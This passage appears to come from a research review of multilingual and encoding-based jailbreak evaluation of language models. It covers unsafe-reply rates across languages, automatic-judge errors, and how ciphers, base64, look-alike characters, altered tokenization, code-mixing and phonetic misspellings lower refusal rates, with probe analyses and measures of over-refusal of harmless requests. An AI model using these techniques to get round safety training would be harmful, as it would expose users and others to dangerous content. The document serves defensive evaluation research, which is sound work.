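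In recent results, the safety gap between languages varies too much across model families for a single figure to describe it. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 test of 61 configurations on MultiJail, the overall share of unsafe replies ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration to 28.1% for one Grok configuration. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the early studies would suggest, but 22 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. On a second set of requests, from *All Languages Matter* (2023), 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English.

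Confusion could explain such a reversal if Grok failed to understand Bengali. Zhang and colleagues had another model check Grok's safe replies for signs of confusion and found them in 2.2%. After correction, English was still 6 to 9 points less safe than each low-resource language. The count of 22 somewhat overstates how widespread the reversal is, since most configurations are the same few models at different sampling settings. Several of the models are also small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

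Anthropic tested a recent frontier model, Fable 5.1, on harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of its replies to the harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless requests. With the system prompt used on claude.ai, 99.53% of those replies were harmless, and it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests. These results pool all seven languages. If one of seven equally represented languages were 20 points worse than the rest, the pooled rate would fall by only about three points. A confused reply can also count as harmless, and none of the seven languages is as low-resource as Zulu or Hmong. An online summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, mentions "minimal differences" across the same languages but gives no breakdown.

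The joint test gives results by language for two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Human raters judged whether replies were safe and relevant, and on average accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10% to 15% of English, but the gap depended strongly on the type of request. For one model, attempts to override its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

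Even these hand-checked scores counted some confused answers as successes. One French prompt told the model to avoid space travel and then asked it to decode an enciphered question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and so got credit for avoiding space travel.

These tests mostly leave out the filters that commercial services add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its 2026 guide *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* that it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from models, filters or both. The Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately.

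### How automatic judges go wrong

Most large studies use another language model as the judge. Its labels can match human ones closely, as in Zhou and colleagues' audit, but accuracy in one set of languages doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with human raters on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The most common cause of disagreement was that the judge often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

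The Japanese results show how much this can matter. Of 400 replies from one model, the human raters found 81 unacceptable. The judge caught 41 of these and raised no false alarms, so it put the unacceptable rate at 10% instead of 20%. In general, if the true harmful rate is $h$, the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful replies and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{observed rate} = s\,h + f(1-h)$$

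A judge that catches 90% of harmful replies in English and 50% in Japanese would make a model that gives harmful replies equally often in both languages look much safer in Japanese. One could correct for $s$ and $f$, but they also vary between models. For the second model in the joint test, the judge caught only 11 of 30 unacceptable Japanese replies. Correcting that result with the first model's detection rate would give an estimate of about 22 unacceptable replies.

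Refusals were even harder for the judge to identify. The raters counted 152 among the first model's 400 Japanese replies, while the judge counted 67. In Farsi, the judge tended to miss refusals that did not come at the very beginning of a reply. In Swahili, it labelled more replies as refusals than the raters did, yet it missed one that opened with the words for "Sorry, I can't". The judge could also miss a leak when the model claimed to be withholding the information. In a French test, it recorded that a password was safe after the model said it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012", which was the password.

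The human labels are also limited. Some languages had only one rater, and the Japanese raters could see the judge's verdicts, which may have increased their agreement with the judge.

Zhang and colleagues found better agreement with a newer judge, GPT-5.2. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80 to 0.83 across ten languages and 0.96 in English. Agreement was good overall, but the higher English figure is a reason to check each language separately. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this, along with reporting rater disagreement by language instead of as one overall score.

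All three early teams translated replies into English before labelling them, which lets a judge work in its strongest language and people rate replies they could not otherwise read. Deng and colleagues argue that judging safety is straightforward enough to tolerate imperfect translation. They measured agreement between human raters and GPT-4 at a kappa of 0.86, but both rated the same English translations, so the score cannot show what the translation changed.

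Translation is a bigger problem when judging whether the model was confused, because a poor translator can garble a clear reply and a fluent one can make nonsense look coherent. In the joint test, annotators called one Telugu reply incomprehensible, but their own estimated translation reads like a fairly ordinary biography of a film star. A judge that saw only the English might decide that the model had misread the request, not that the reply was unusable. These errors are likely to be most frequent in low-resource languages, where researchers expect the largest safety gap. Having native speakers label a sample of the original replies would show how often translation changes the label.

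### Why leaving out misunderstood requests can mislead

Dropping the requests that the model misunderstood and comparing refusal on the rest may not solve the problem, because the change of form affects which requests remain, as in Zhou and colleagues' check on Gemini.

Suppose that half of 100 requests are blunt and half are technical. In English, the model refuses all the blunt ones and 60% of the technical ones, or 80 in total. In translation, it understands all the blunt requests but only ten of the technical ones. It refuses those it understands at the same rates as in English, so it refuses 56 of 60, or 93%. Its refusal rate seems to have risen by 13 points, although translation changed only which requests it understood.

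Shen and colleagues' harmful rate can have this problem because it leaves out irrelevant replies. Llama 2's chat model had a harmful rate of 35.6% in high-resource languages and 57.0% in low-resource ones, but its following rates, the shares of replies that were relevant, were 90.8% and 36.8%. Multiplying the averages suggests that it gave harmful replies to about a third of all requests in high-resource languages and about a fifth in low-resource ones. The model therefore looks safer in low-resource languages if irrelevant replies are counted.

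Comparing both versions on only the 60 requests the model understood removes the error in the invented example, because the English refusal rate for those requests is also 93%. The result then applies only to requests the model still understands after the change. The model may also understand a different set of requests in each language, so results for two languages are not directly comparable.

Inferring understanding from the reply is also risky, because a short refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request or refused only because the text looked strange. Counting every refusal as understood makes a model that refuses whenever it is confused seem very good at recognising harm. A separate test of understanding avoids this. Researchers use decoding checks for ciphers and comprehension-conditioned scores for speech for much the same purpose. Even so, a model that can translate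 a request when asked may not have understood it while deciding how to answer.

A safer approach is to report every label and work out how far the confused replies could change the result. Zhang and colleagues treated invalid replies as missing at random, which assumes that they would have resembled the rest. Only 0.7% of their replies were invalid or missing, so the assumption hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal in Yong and colleagues' data. If GPT-4 had understood every request, the harmful share could have been anywhere from 29% to 95% in Hmong and from 53% to 83% in Zulu, depending on how it responded to the requests that had drawn unclear replies. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the replies alone in which language GPT-4's refusal training was weaker.

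## Ciphers and altered characters

Translation can slightly change the meaning of a request, and checking for this takes native speakers. Encodings largely avoid this problem because a program can decode the text and confirm that nothing is missing. Base64, the encoding in the stop sign example, writes computer data as letters and digits. Classical ciphers replace each letter with another letter or sign. The Caesar cipher shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Other changes leave the text legible to a person. They swap letters for look-alikes from another alphabet (homoglyphs), use decorative versions of the letters, or place invisible characters between them.

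A person may not notice look-alike characters, but the model receives different tokens than it would for the original text. In the tests in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, it received about four times as many tokens per character.

Most tests put the altered text in a template that names the encoding and asks the model to work with it, so researchers have to separate the template's effect from that of the altered characters.

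### Early cipher tests

Wei and colleagues sent their 32 harmful requests in base64 and asked for base64 answers. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of them and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% in plain text. When they encoded only the input, the figures were 9% and 0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear. It also failed on a harmless control question in base64, so it probably could not read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that some weaknesses appear only once a model is capable enough to follow encoded requests.

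Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*. In their template, they told the model that it was a cipher expert, explained the cipher and gave three examples of harmful answers. The table shows GPT-4's results on English requests about crimes. People judged whether a sample of replies made sense, and GPT-4 judged whether replies were unsafe.

| Form of the request | Replies that made sense | Unsafe, with harmful examples | Unsafe, with harmless examples |
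|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 86% | 55.3% | 39.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 94% | 73.4% | 25.6% |
| Number codes for letters (ASCII) | 100% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary English in a cipher template | 96% | 70.9% | 1.0% |

In the test shown in the bottom row, Yuan and colleagues kept the expert role and the examples but wrote everything in ordinary English instead of a cipher, and still got unsafe replies to 70.9% of requests. They suggested that the model has a "secret cipher" of its own. A simpler explanation is that the role and the harmful examples together weakened refusal, which would be a case of competing objectives. The rate was 1.0% when they either removed the role or replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones.

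Morse code and the Caesar cipher still drew many unsafe replies when the examples were harmless, so the cipher itself probably mattered. With number codes, the unsafe examples seem to have caused nearly all of the effect.

Both papers took their results as evidence of mismatched generalization, but neither reported how often the models refused harmless encoded requests. Wei and colleagues used a single harmless control question and scored whether the model answered it correctly. This can show that a model cannot decode the text, but it doesn't provide a refusal rate.

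### Adding harmless requests

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports a more complete test. The researchers gave four small open models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and its 100 harmless requests on matching topics. Each model received every request in three forms: plain text, plain text inside the template (the template arm), and look-alike characters inside the template. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

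The main measure is the harm gap, the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, a harm gap of 82 points. With look-alike characters, it refused 99 of each, so the gap was zero. Qwen2.5 7B's gap fell from 81 points to 61. The table gives the refusal rates for all four models, including Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B.

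| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harm gap, plain | Harmful, altered | Harmless, altered | Harm gap, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

When characters were altered, Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose even more, from 1% to 63%. A test of only harmful requests in altered characters would make Mistral seem much safer than before, and the four models would look about equally safe. The drop in the harm gap (the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones) is statistically clear for the other three models, but Mistral's 9-point drop could be chance (95% interval: −6 to 24).

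In these figures, the judge also counted replies as refusals if they merely repeated the request or were irrelevant to it. Two other language models labelled a sample of 200 replies. After weighting, one put 63% of the judge's refusals in those two groups, and the other put 49%. A harm gap of zero shows that the model treated harmful and harmless requests alike, but many of the "refusals" may be what the previous section called misread or unusable replies.

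The researchers also read 11 papers on attacks that transform the input. Only one had enciphered harmless requests and reported how often they were wrongly flagged as unsafe. The rate reached 40% for one model. The same check is useful for guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen requests for a chat model. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a guard wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 ordinary harmless requests in a Russian test set (1.6%), but 500 of 3,599 altered ones (13.9%). During the guard's development, changes that reduced one type of error on altered text, either missed harm or false alarms, repeatedly increased the other.

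### Separating the template from the characters

With the template arm, the loss of harm gap splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}} = \underbrace{(\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{template}})}_{\text{template}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_{\text{template}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}})}_{\text{characters}}$$

These results, in percentage points, come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

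| Model | Gap, plain | Gap, template only | Gap, altered | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

The template alone removed most of Llama's harm gap. Putting unaltered text in the template raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. In Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the altered characters accounted for the loss. A researcher who compared only plain and encoded requests would have attributed the loss to the characters in both models.

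The split has two weaknesses. In the template arm, the template describes an encoding that the request doesn't use, and a model may react to that mismatch. The researchers never sent look-alike characters without the template, so the "characters" column measures the characters' effect only when the template is present. A test without the template would be easy to add for alterations that a model can read without instructions.

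### Another alteration and later training

The researchers tried six other alterations, but only one passed their checks on more than one model. It replaces ordinary letters with the bold letters that Unicode, the standard for computer text, provides for mathematics. Llama refused 59% of harmful and 41% of harmless requests in bold letters, a gap of 18 points instead of zero. Qwen's gap was 77 points, close to its plain-text result. Llama's complete loss of the gap therefore depended on the alteration as well as the model, so testing one encoding does not show how a model will respond to the others.

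Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, so it is possible to see how training changes the harm gap. The model learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning and from pairs of better and worse answers in preference training. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for answers that a program can check.

| | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
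|---|---|---|---|
| Harm gap, plain text | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Harmful requests refused, look-alikes | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Harmless requests refused, look-alikes | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Harm gap, look-alikes | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Gap lost to the altered form | 35 | 50 | 34 |

The harm gap for look-alike text rose by 26 points (95% interval 14 to 38), more than doubling. The usual measure, which counts only refusals of harmful requests, fell slightly and so would not have shown this improvement. But the gap for plain text grew by almost as much, so the difference between the two forms stayed about the same.

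An early version of this analysis had no plain-text results. The researchers saw refusals of harmless encoded requests fall and concluded that training was repairing the effect of the encoding. They withdrew the claim when they found that refusals of harmless plain requests had fallen too. In the final results, training on ordinary text carried over to altered text but didn't close the gap between the two.

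### Checking whether the model can decode

In a decoding screen, researchers ask a model to restate an altered request in plain text to test whether the model can read it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) applied one before testing how well attacks worked. None of the models it tested could decode ROT13, a version of the Caesar cipher, so the researchers reported no results for it. They also left Llama 3.1 8B out of the base64 test because it could not decode base64.

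In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the four models could restate 88% to 98% of the harmful requests written in look-alike characters. The researchers also checked harmless requests, because a model might refuse those more often just because it decodes them less well. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and encoding, the decoding rates for harmful and harmless requests were within two percentage points of each other. In the exception, Tülu restated 88% of the harmful requests written in look-alike characters and 78% of the harmless ones.

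Together with the two refusal rates, the screen distinguishes three patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Requests restated | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot decode | Mistral 7B, bold letters | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects the format | Llama 3.1 8B, look-alikes | At least 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Decodes but often fails to refuse | Tülu 3 8B, bold letters | 100% | 44% | 6% |

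Mistral and Llama have the same refusal rates here, and only the decoding screen distinguishes them. Mistral failed to read the text, while Llama could read it, at least when asked to restate it, but no longer treated harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Tülu is closest to the case Wei and colleagues had in mind, since it understood the requests and refused fewer than half of the harmful ones, compared with 95% in plain text.

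Tülu's harm gap was similar with bold letters (38 points) and look-alikes (42 points) in the same run, but the underlying problems were opposite. It refused too few harmful requests with bold letters, and it refused 51% of harmless requests with look-alikes. Researchers can't see this difference from the gap alone, so they should also report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

This kind of test can show whether the model failed to read the request, and whether it then refused too much or too little. It cannot distinguish a failure to recognise harm from a failure to act on that recognition. These examples also come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. More capable models can decode more, so the same encoding may test whether a small model can read the request, but test how a large one recognises and responds to harm.

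### Errors that make models look safe

The researchers list twelve errors they found in their own methods. Six of them made models look safer than the evidence justified:

| Error | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No plain-text baseline | A high refusal rate on encoded requests has nothing to be compared with |
| No harmless requests | Refusing everything looks the same as recognising harm |
| Repeated requests counted as refusals | A reply that only copies the altered text passes as safe |
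| Missing measurements recorded as "not decoded" | A limit of the method looks like a limit of the model |
| Decoding scored by near-exact match | One wrong word makes a good decoding count as a failure |
| A required check never applied to older results | Unreliable figures stay in the analysis |

When the researchers gave the judge replies that only repeated the altered request, it labelled all 1,500 as refusals. They now recompute each harm gap without such replies and reject the result if the gap changes too much. This check ruled out four of nine results for the Tülu stages, all for encodings other than look-alikes. Correcting the decoding score changed 328 results from failure to success.

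One error made the model look less safe instead. A judge meant to detect successful attacks flagged 61% to 70% of the replies to harmless plain requests, which contained no attack. It was mostly detecting whether the model had answered. The researchers think errors generally make models look safer because a broken test usually reports that no attack succeeded, and nobody checks a reassuring result for bugs.

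### Whether harm is readable after decoding

The researchers trained a probe on plain requests and applied it to the same requests in altered characters to test whether the models still registered harm. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, but the researchers later withdrew the result. If a model can decode an altered request, its activations resemble those for the plain version, so the probe could succeed by matching the request to one in its training data.

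When the researchers tested the probe on requests it had not seen, its AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. The probe did better on unseen plain requests, so the signal of harm may have weakened, but the researchers consider the evidence too limited to tell.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied stricter checks to two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They tried 19 alterations and counted the ones where a probe trained on plain text seemed to detect harm. Each row of the table adds a check to those in the rows above.

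| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | 17 | 12 |
| Better than chance among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Clearly better than on text the base model cannot decode | 4 | 4 |
| Still better on requests the probe has not seen | 3 | 4 |

Length mattered because the harmful requests were longer on average, and every encoding preserved that difference. With one Caesar cipher, the probe seemed to detect harm in 77 of 100 harmful requests, while Llama Guard 3 blocked none of them. This was the most striking result before the later checks, but Llama Guard 3's base model could not decode that cipher, so the probe must have been picking up something other than harm.

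The result held up in both guards for requests with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard 3 let through about 8 of 100 harmful requests in which the probe could detect harm, and WildGuard about 7. With a probe that had already seen the requests, the counts were 17 and 23. Zhang, Feng and colleagues report the guards' recognition of harm in true ciphers as unmeasured, because a linear probe may miss information stored in another way.

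A more direct approach is to teach a model a cipher and test whether a probe can then detect harm in the enciphered text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary text. On five ciphers that the model could not read, the probe's AUROC was about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model to use the ciphers, the same probe, without retraining, reached up to 0.99, almost its score on plain text. This suggests that the model recognises harm once it can decode the text, although other changes from fine-tuning may have contributed to the result.

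*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports over 99% accuracy for probes on models that had learned to answer harmful requests in cipher. If these probes detect harm, the models answered despite a readable signal of it, so the failure came after recognition. But the benchmark contains no harmless requests in cipher for those models. Some of the accuracy could therefore come from recognising encoded text rather than harm, which is the ambiguity the benign arm is meant to remove.

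Signs that a request is harmful may also appear too late in a model's layers to affect whether it refuses. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) taught three small models a substitution cipher through examples in the prompt, then measured a signal that normally precedes refusal, at the layers where that signal usually forms. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the cipher reduced the signal by 88%. In later layers, the signal rose above its level for harmless requests, after the point where an attention head normally helps start a refusal.

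Frank then replaced that head's activation with the one from the plain version of the same request. An automatic check counted 58 refusals among 120 encoded requests, compared with none before. This suggests that the later layers could still produce a refusal if they received the right signal in time. A similar test on Qwen3-8B produced no refusals, but that model had refused only 9 of the 120 requests in plain text, so there was little refusal to restore. The late rise in Phi-4-mini could mean that the model had worked out what the request meant, or it could be a by-product of processing the cipher.

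## Misspellings, mixed languages and changed scripts

Few people write to a chatbot in base64, but many misspell words, mix two languages in a sentence or type Hindi in Latin letters. In *Script Gap* (2025), a study of medical messages in India, 56% of the messages to one maternal health organisation were romanised (written in Latin letters). Models can usually read misspelled, mixed-language or romanised text without decoding instructions, so researchers can test it without a template. They still have to find out whether a failure comes from how the text is split into tokens or from a later step.

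### How a tokenizer splits a word

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The tokenizer later applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. Common words often end up as one token and rarer words as several. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" would also spell it (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*).

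The tokenizer's merges depend on exact letters, not on sound. Readers will recognise "dezain" as "design", but the merges that build "design" don't apply to the new spelling, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces that also occur in unrelated words.

The model then has to rebuild the word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split common English words into artificial pieces and compared the models' activations with those for the whole word. In the early layers, attention carries information from the first piece to the last, and an MLP combines them. This happened in the first 6% to 30% of the layers in all twelve models, but the process can fail. Llama 2 7B rebuilt "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced", but when it received "advance" and "d", it seemed to treat the "d" as the start of a new word and predicted continuations such as "raft".

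Models can often understand text that has been split into single characters. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) found that chat models given such text kept up to 90.8% of their performance across 20 benchmarks. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that models rebuild the words internally and rely on them, because performance dropped when the researchers removed the rebuilt words from the early activations. Some models handle single characters much better than others. Accuracy on four sets of questions fell by 4 to 8 points in Gemma 2 9B and by 31 to 36 points in Llama 3.2 3B.

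### Changing only the split

Misspelling a word changes both its letters and its tokens. Geh and colleagues tested the effect of the tokens alone by keeping every letter and changing only how the text was split into tokens. They searched for splits that made a chosen compliant reply more likely, and scored the model's answers from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (a relevant and accurate one). On AdvBench, the average score rose from 0.02 in all three models to 0.28 in Llama 3, 0.15 in Gemma 2 and 0.21 in OLMo 2.

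Changing the tokenization alone can therefore weaken refusal. But the search selected splits that did so, which means these scores don't show how much an ordinary misspelling weakens it. The test is also impractical in some languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen's tokenizer already splits ordinary text in nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, almost into single characters, so there are few other splits to compare.

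Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, suggest that this weakness may arise because safety training lacks deliberately fragmented text. They found none in three public safety-training datasets. In tests on five models, alterations chosen to break up sensitive words removed the usual first token of a refusal for 80% to 100% of the requests that the models had previously refused. Replies without that token were not necessarily harmful.

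### From English to misspelt Hindi-English

*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) makes the most detailed case for attributing these failures to the tokenizer. Aswal and Jaiswal took 460 harmful questions and rewrote each one as a hypothetical scenario in English. They then replaced some of the English with romanised Hindi, and finally misspelt the sensitive words while keeping their sound. The misspellings affected about 11% of each prompt.

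GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it was relevant to the English version of the request. The relevance rate leaves out refusals. These are the results without a jailbreak template, averaged over six sampling settings:

| Model | Success, English | Success, mixed | Success, mixed and misspelt | Relevance, English | Relevance, mixed | Relevance, mixed and misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
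| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 24.8% | 49.7% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 34.3% | 62.8% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.5% | 65.0% | 54.7% | 98.4% | 89.4% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 98.8% | 94.0% | 74.5% |

Both steps clearly increased harmful answers in GPT-4o mini and Llama, and the answers stayed on topic. In Gemma and Mistral, misspelling lowered both success and relevance, so these models probably missed part of the meaning. The relevance rate covers only the requests a model answered, so even a rate near 100% doesn't show that the model understood the ones it refused.

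Mixing more languages seems to make a request harder for a model to understand. Aswal and Jaiswal also rewrote their scenarios with the method of *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (2025), which combines up to ten languages in one request. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 23% of these requests. When it did not refuse, only 56% of its answers were relevant.

Llama could evidently still refuse a misspelt request if something else in the prompt looked suspicious. When Aswal and Jaiswal added well-known jailbreak templates to the misspelt requests, the attack success rate against Llama fell from 63% to between 0% and 2% with three of the templates, and to 21% with the fourth.

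The last step may also have changed more than spelling. In the example Aswal and Jaiswal use for their internal analysis, the misspelt version replaces ordinary English words in the mixed version with Hindi ones, and also translates one of the sensitive words. Some of the increase between the two versions could therefore come from the additional Hindi. A version with the same Hindi words in standard spelling would separate the two effects.

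The main test included no harmless prompts for comparison, but a test of filters shows why they are needed. OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 61% of the harmful English prompts and 7% of the misspelt ones. A filter that blocks improbable text would not help, because a small language model assigned similar probabilities to harmless and harmful misspelt prompts.

### Tracing the misspelt words through the model

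Aswal and Jaiswal then examined Llama 3 8B with an attribution method, which estimates how much each input token contributes to a refusal. In English and in the mixed version, the sensitive words contributed strongly in the early layers, and some still did at layer 16. After misspelling, the fragments of these words contributed much less.

This fits the idea that broken words fail to trigger refusal, but Aswal and Jaiswal chose prompts for which misspelling had already raised the attack success rate. Without the same analysis of misspelt prompts that Llama still refused, it is unclear whether the scores are lower when the model fails to refuse.

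They also trained a probe at each layer to separate harmful from harmless English prompts, and applied it without retraining to the misspelt versions. On English, it was about 99% accurate at every layer. On misspelt prompts, its accuracy was:

| Part of the model | Accuracy on misspelt prompts |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings, before the first layer | About 50% |
| Layers 7 to 17 | About 99% |
| Layers 24 to 32 | About 50% |

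The two classes are equally common, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The signal the probe uses is therefore missing at the start, appears as the model processes the fragments, and is lost again later.

The probe may be detecting topic or style instead of harm. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset, a general collection of instructions, and GPT-4o mini rewrote them, whereas people wrote the harmful versions. The late drop could also occur while harmful and harmless prompts remain separate. If misspelling shifts all the activations in the same direction, the probe may put every prompt in one class and score 50%. Reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed cut-off, would help to rule this out.

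### Retraining the later layers

To test whether the later layers were responsible, Aswal and Jaiswal froze Llama up to layer 17 and trained layers 18 to 32 to treat misspelt prompts like their English counterparts. The training combined two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\left(1-\cos(\bar h_l^{\text{en}}, \bar h_l^{\text{mis}})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \tau^2\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{en}} \,\|\, p_{\text{mis}})$$

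The alignment loss is small when the average activations $\bar h_l$ for the two versions point in the same direction at each trained layer. The distillation loss is small when the two versions lead to the same next-token probabilities $p$. KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and $\tau = 2$ smooths them.

The test used 521 AdvBench requests that other fine-tuned models had mixed and misspelt automatically. With both losses, the success rate fell from 46% to 22%. An appendix shows which loss was responsible:

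| Training of layers 18 to 32 | Success | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 94% |
| Alignment loss only | 40% | 42% |
| Distillation loss only | 19% | 86% |
| Both losses | 22% | 91% |

Copying the English outputs accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. Aligning the activations restored the probe's accuracy in the later layers but barely reduced harmful answers, and it made many replies irrelevant. So even if the drop in probe accuracy is real, reversing it is not enough to restore refusal.

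Aswal and Jaiswal stress that they used no refusal labels. But the model learned to copy English outputs that included refusals, so the training still taught it to refuse misspelt requests. It may have taught the model to refuse any misspelt Hindi-English request, harmful or not. The test included no harmless misspelt requests, so it cannot show whether the harm gap recovered.

### Whether tokenization is the root cause

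Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that tokenization is the root cause, but their probe results, taken at face value, suggest that at least part of the failure happens later. The middle layers still separated harmful from harmless prompts despite the fragmentation, yet the model often answered the harmful ones. Fragmentation could still have started the problem if the rebuilt signal of harmfulness was too weak or arrived too late, like the delayed signal that Frank found with a cipher.

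The retraining result doesn't show where the fault began. If the model learned to refuse harmful requests specifically, the frozen early layers must have passed on enough information to identify them. But training the later layers to copy English outputs could restore refusal even if the fault began in the early layers, because the later layers could learn to compensate for a poor signal.

Mixing languages without deliberate misspellings can also increase harmful answers, which is further evidence that broken keywords are not the whole explanation. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) combined English with each of ten other languages, which supplied the grammar and about 60% of each prompt. On requests about widely recognised harms, the average share of harmful answers rose from 9% to 68% in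 a 4-billion-parameter Phi model, from 28% to 49% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 18% to 72% in Mistral 7B. On requests about harms specific to one culture, Llama and Mistral already gave harmful answers to about 74% of the English prompts, which left less room for an increase.

Attribution scores for the harmful words fell here too when the English version drew a harmless answer and the mixed version a harmful one. But Banerjee and colleagues measured each word's contribution to the reply the model gave, and a word may matter less to a harmful answer than to a refusal because the two replies are different. Aswal and Jaiswal avoided this problem by using a refusal as the target for every version.

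Banerjee and colleagues tested which words matter by translating only a few words of English questions and asking Mistral for a mixed-language answer. With Bengali, the share of harmful answers was 28% when one of the most toxic words was translated and 18% when two were, compared with 64% for fully mixed questions. Translating less toxic words gave an average of about 64% across languages, not far below the 72% for full mixing. These results suggest that unfamiliar keywords don't cause the failure, because translating the most toxic words would then have had the largest effect. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context around toxic words matters more than the words themselves.

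However, translation may have softened the toxic words. In one of the paper's examples, the model took the Bengali replacement for "psychopaths" to mean mad people in general. The comparison also doesn't include unchanged English questions with the same instruction to answer in two languages, so it can't show how much that instruction contributed.

When Zhou and colleagues translated only one part of a prompt, as described earlier, the result pointed the other way. Mistral Small 4 refused less often when the harmful content was in Spanish than when the request was. The two results are compatible if translating harmful words reduces refusals but also makes some answers less harmful.

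### How the form of the change affects failure

The Minionese benchmark allows a broader comparison because Ifebi and colleagues applied four changes to the same pairs of requests in 18 languages: plain translation, repeated translation, translation of only the words that differ within a pair, and transliteration (writing the translation in another script). They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

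With plain translation, compliance depended mainly on how much training text a language has. Llama's average compliance rate was about 8% in the five best-resourced languages, but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Translating only the differing words narrowed the gap between languages, with rates of 85% in Zulu and 82% in Yoruba.

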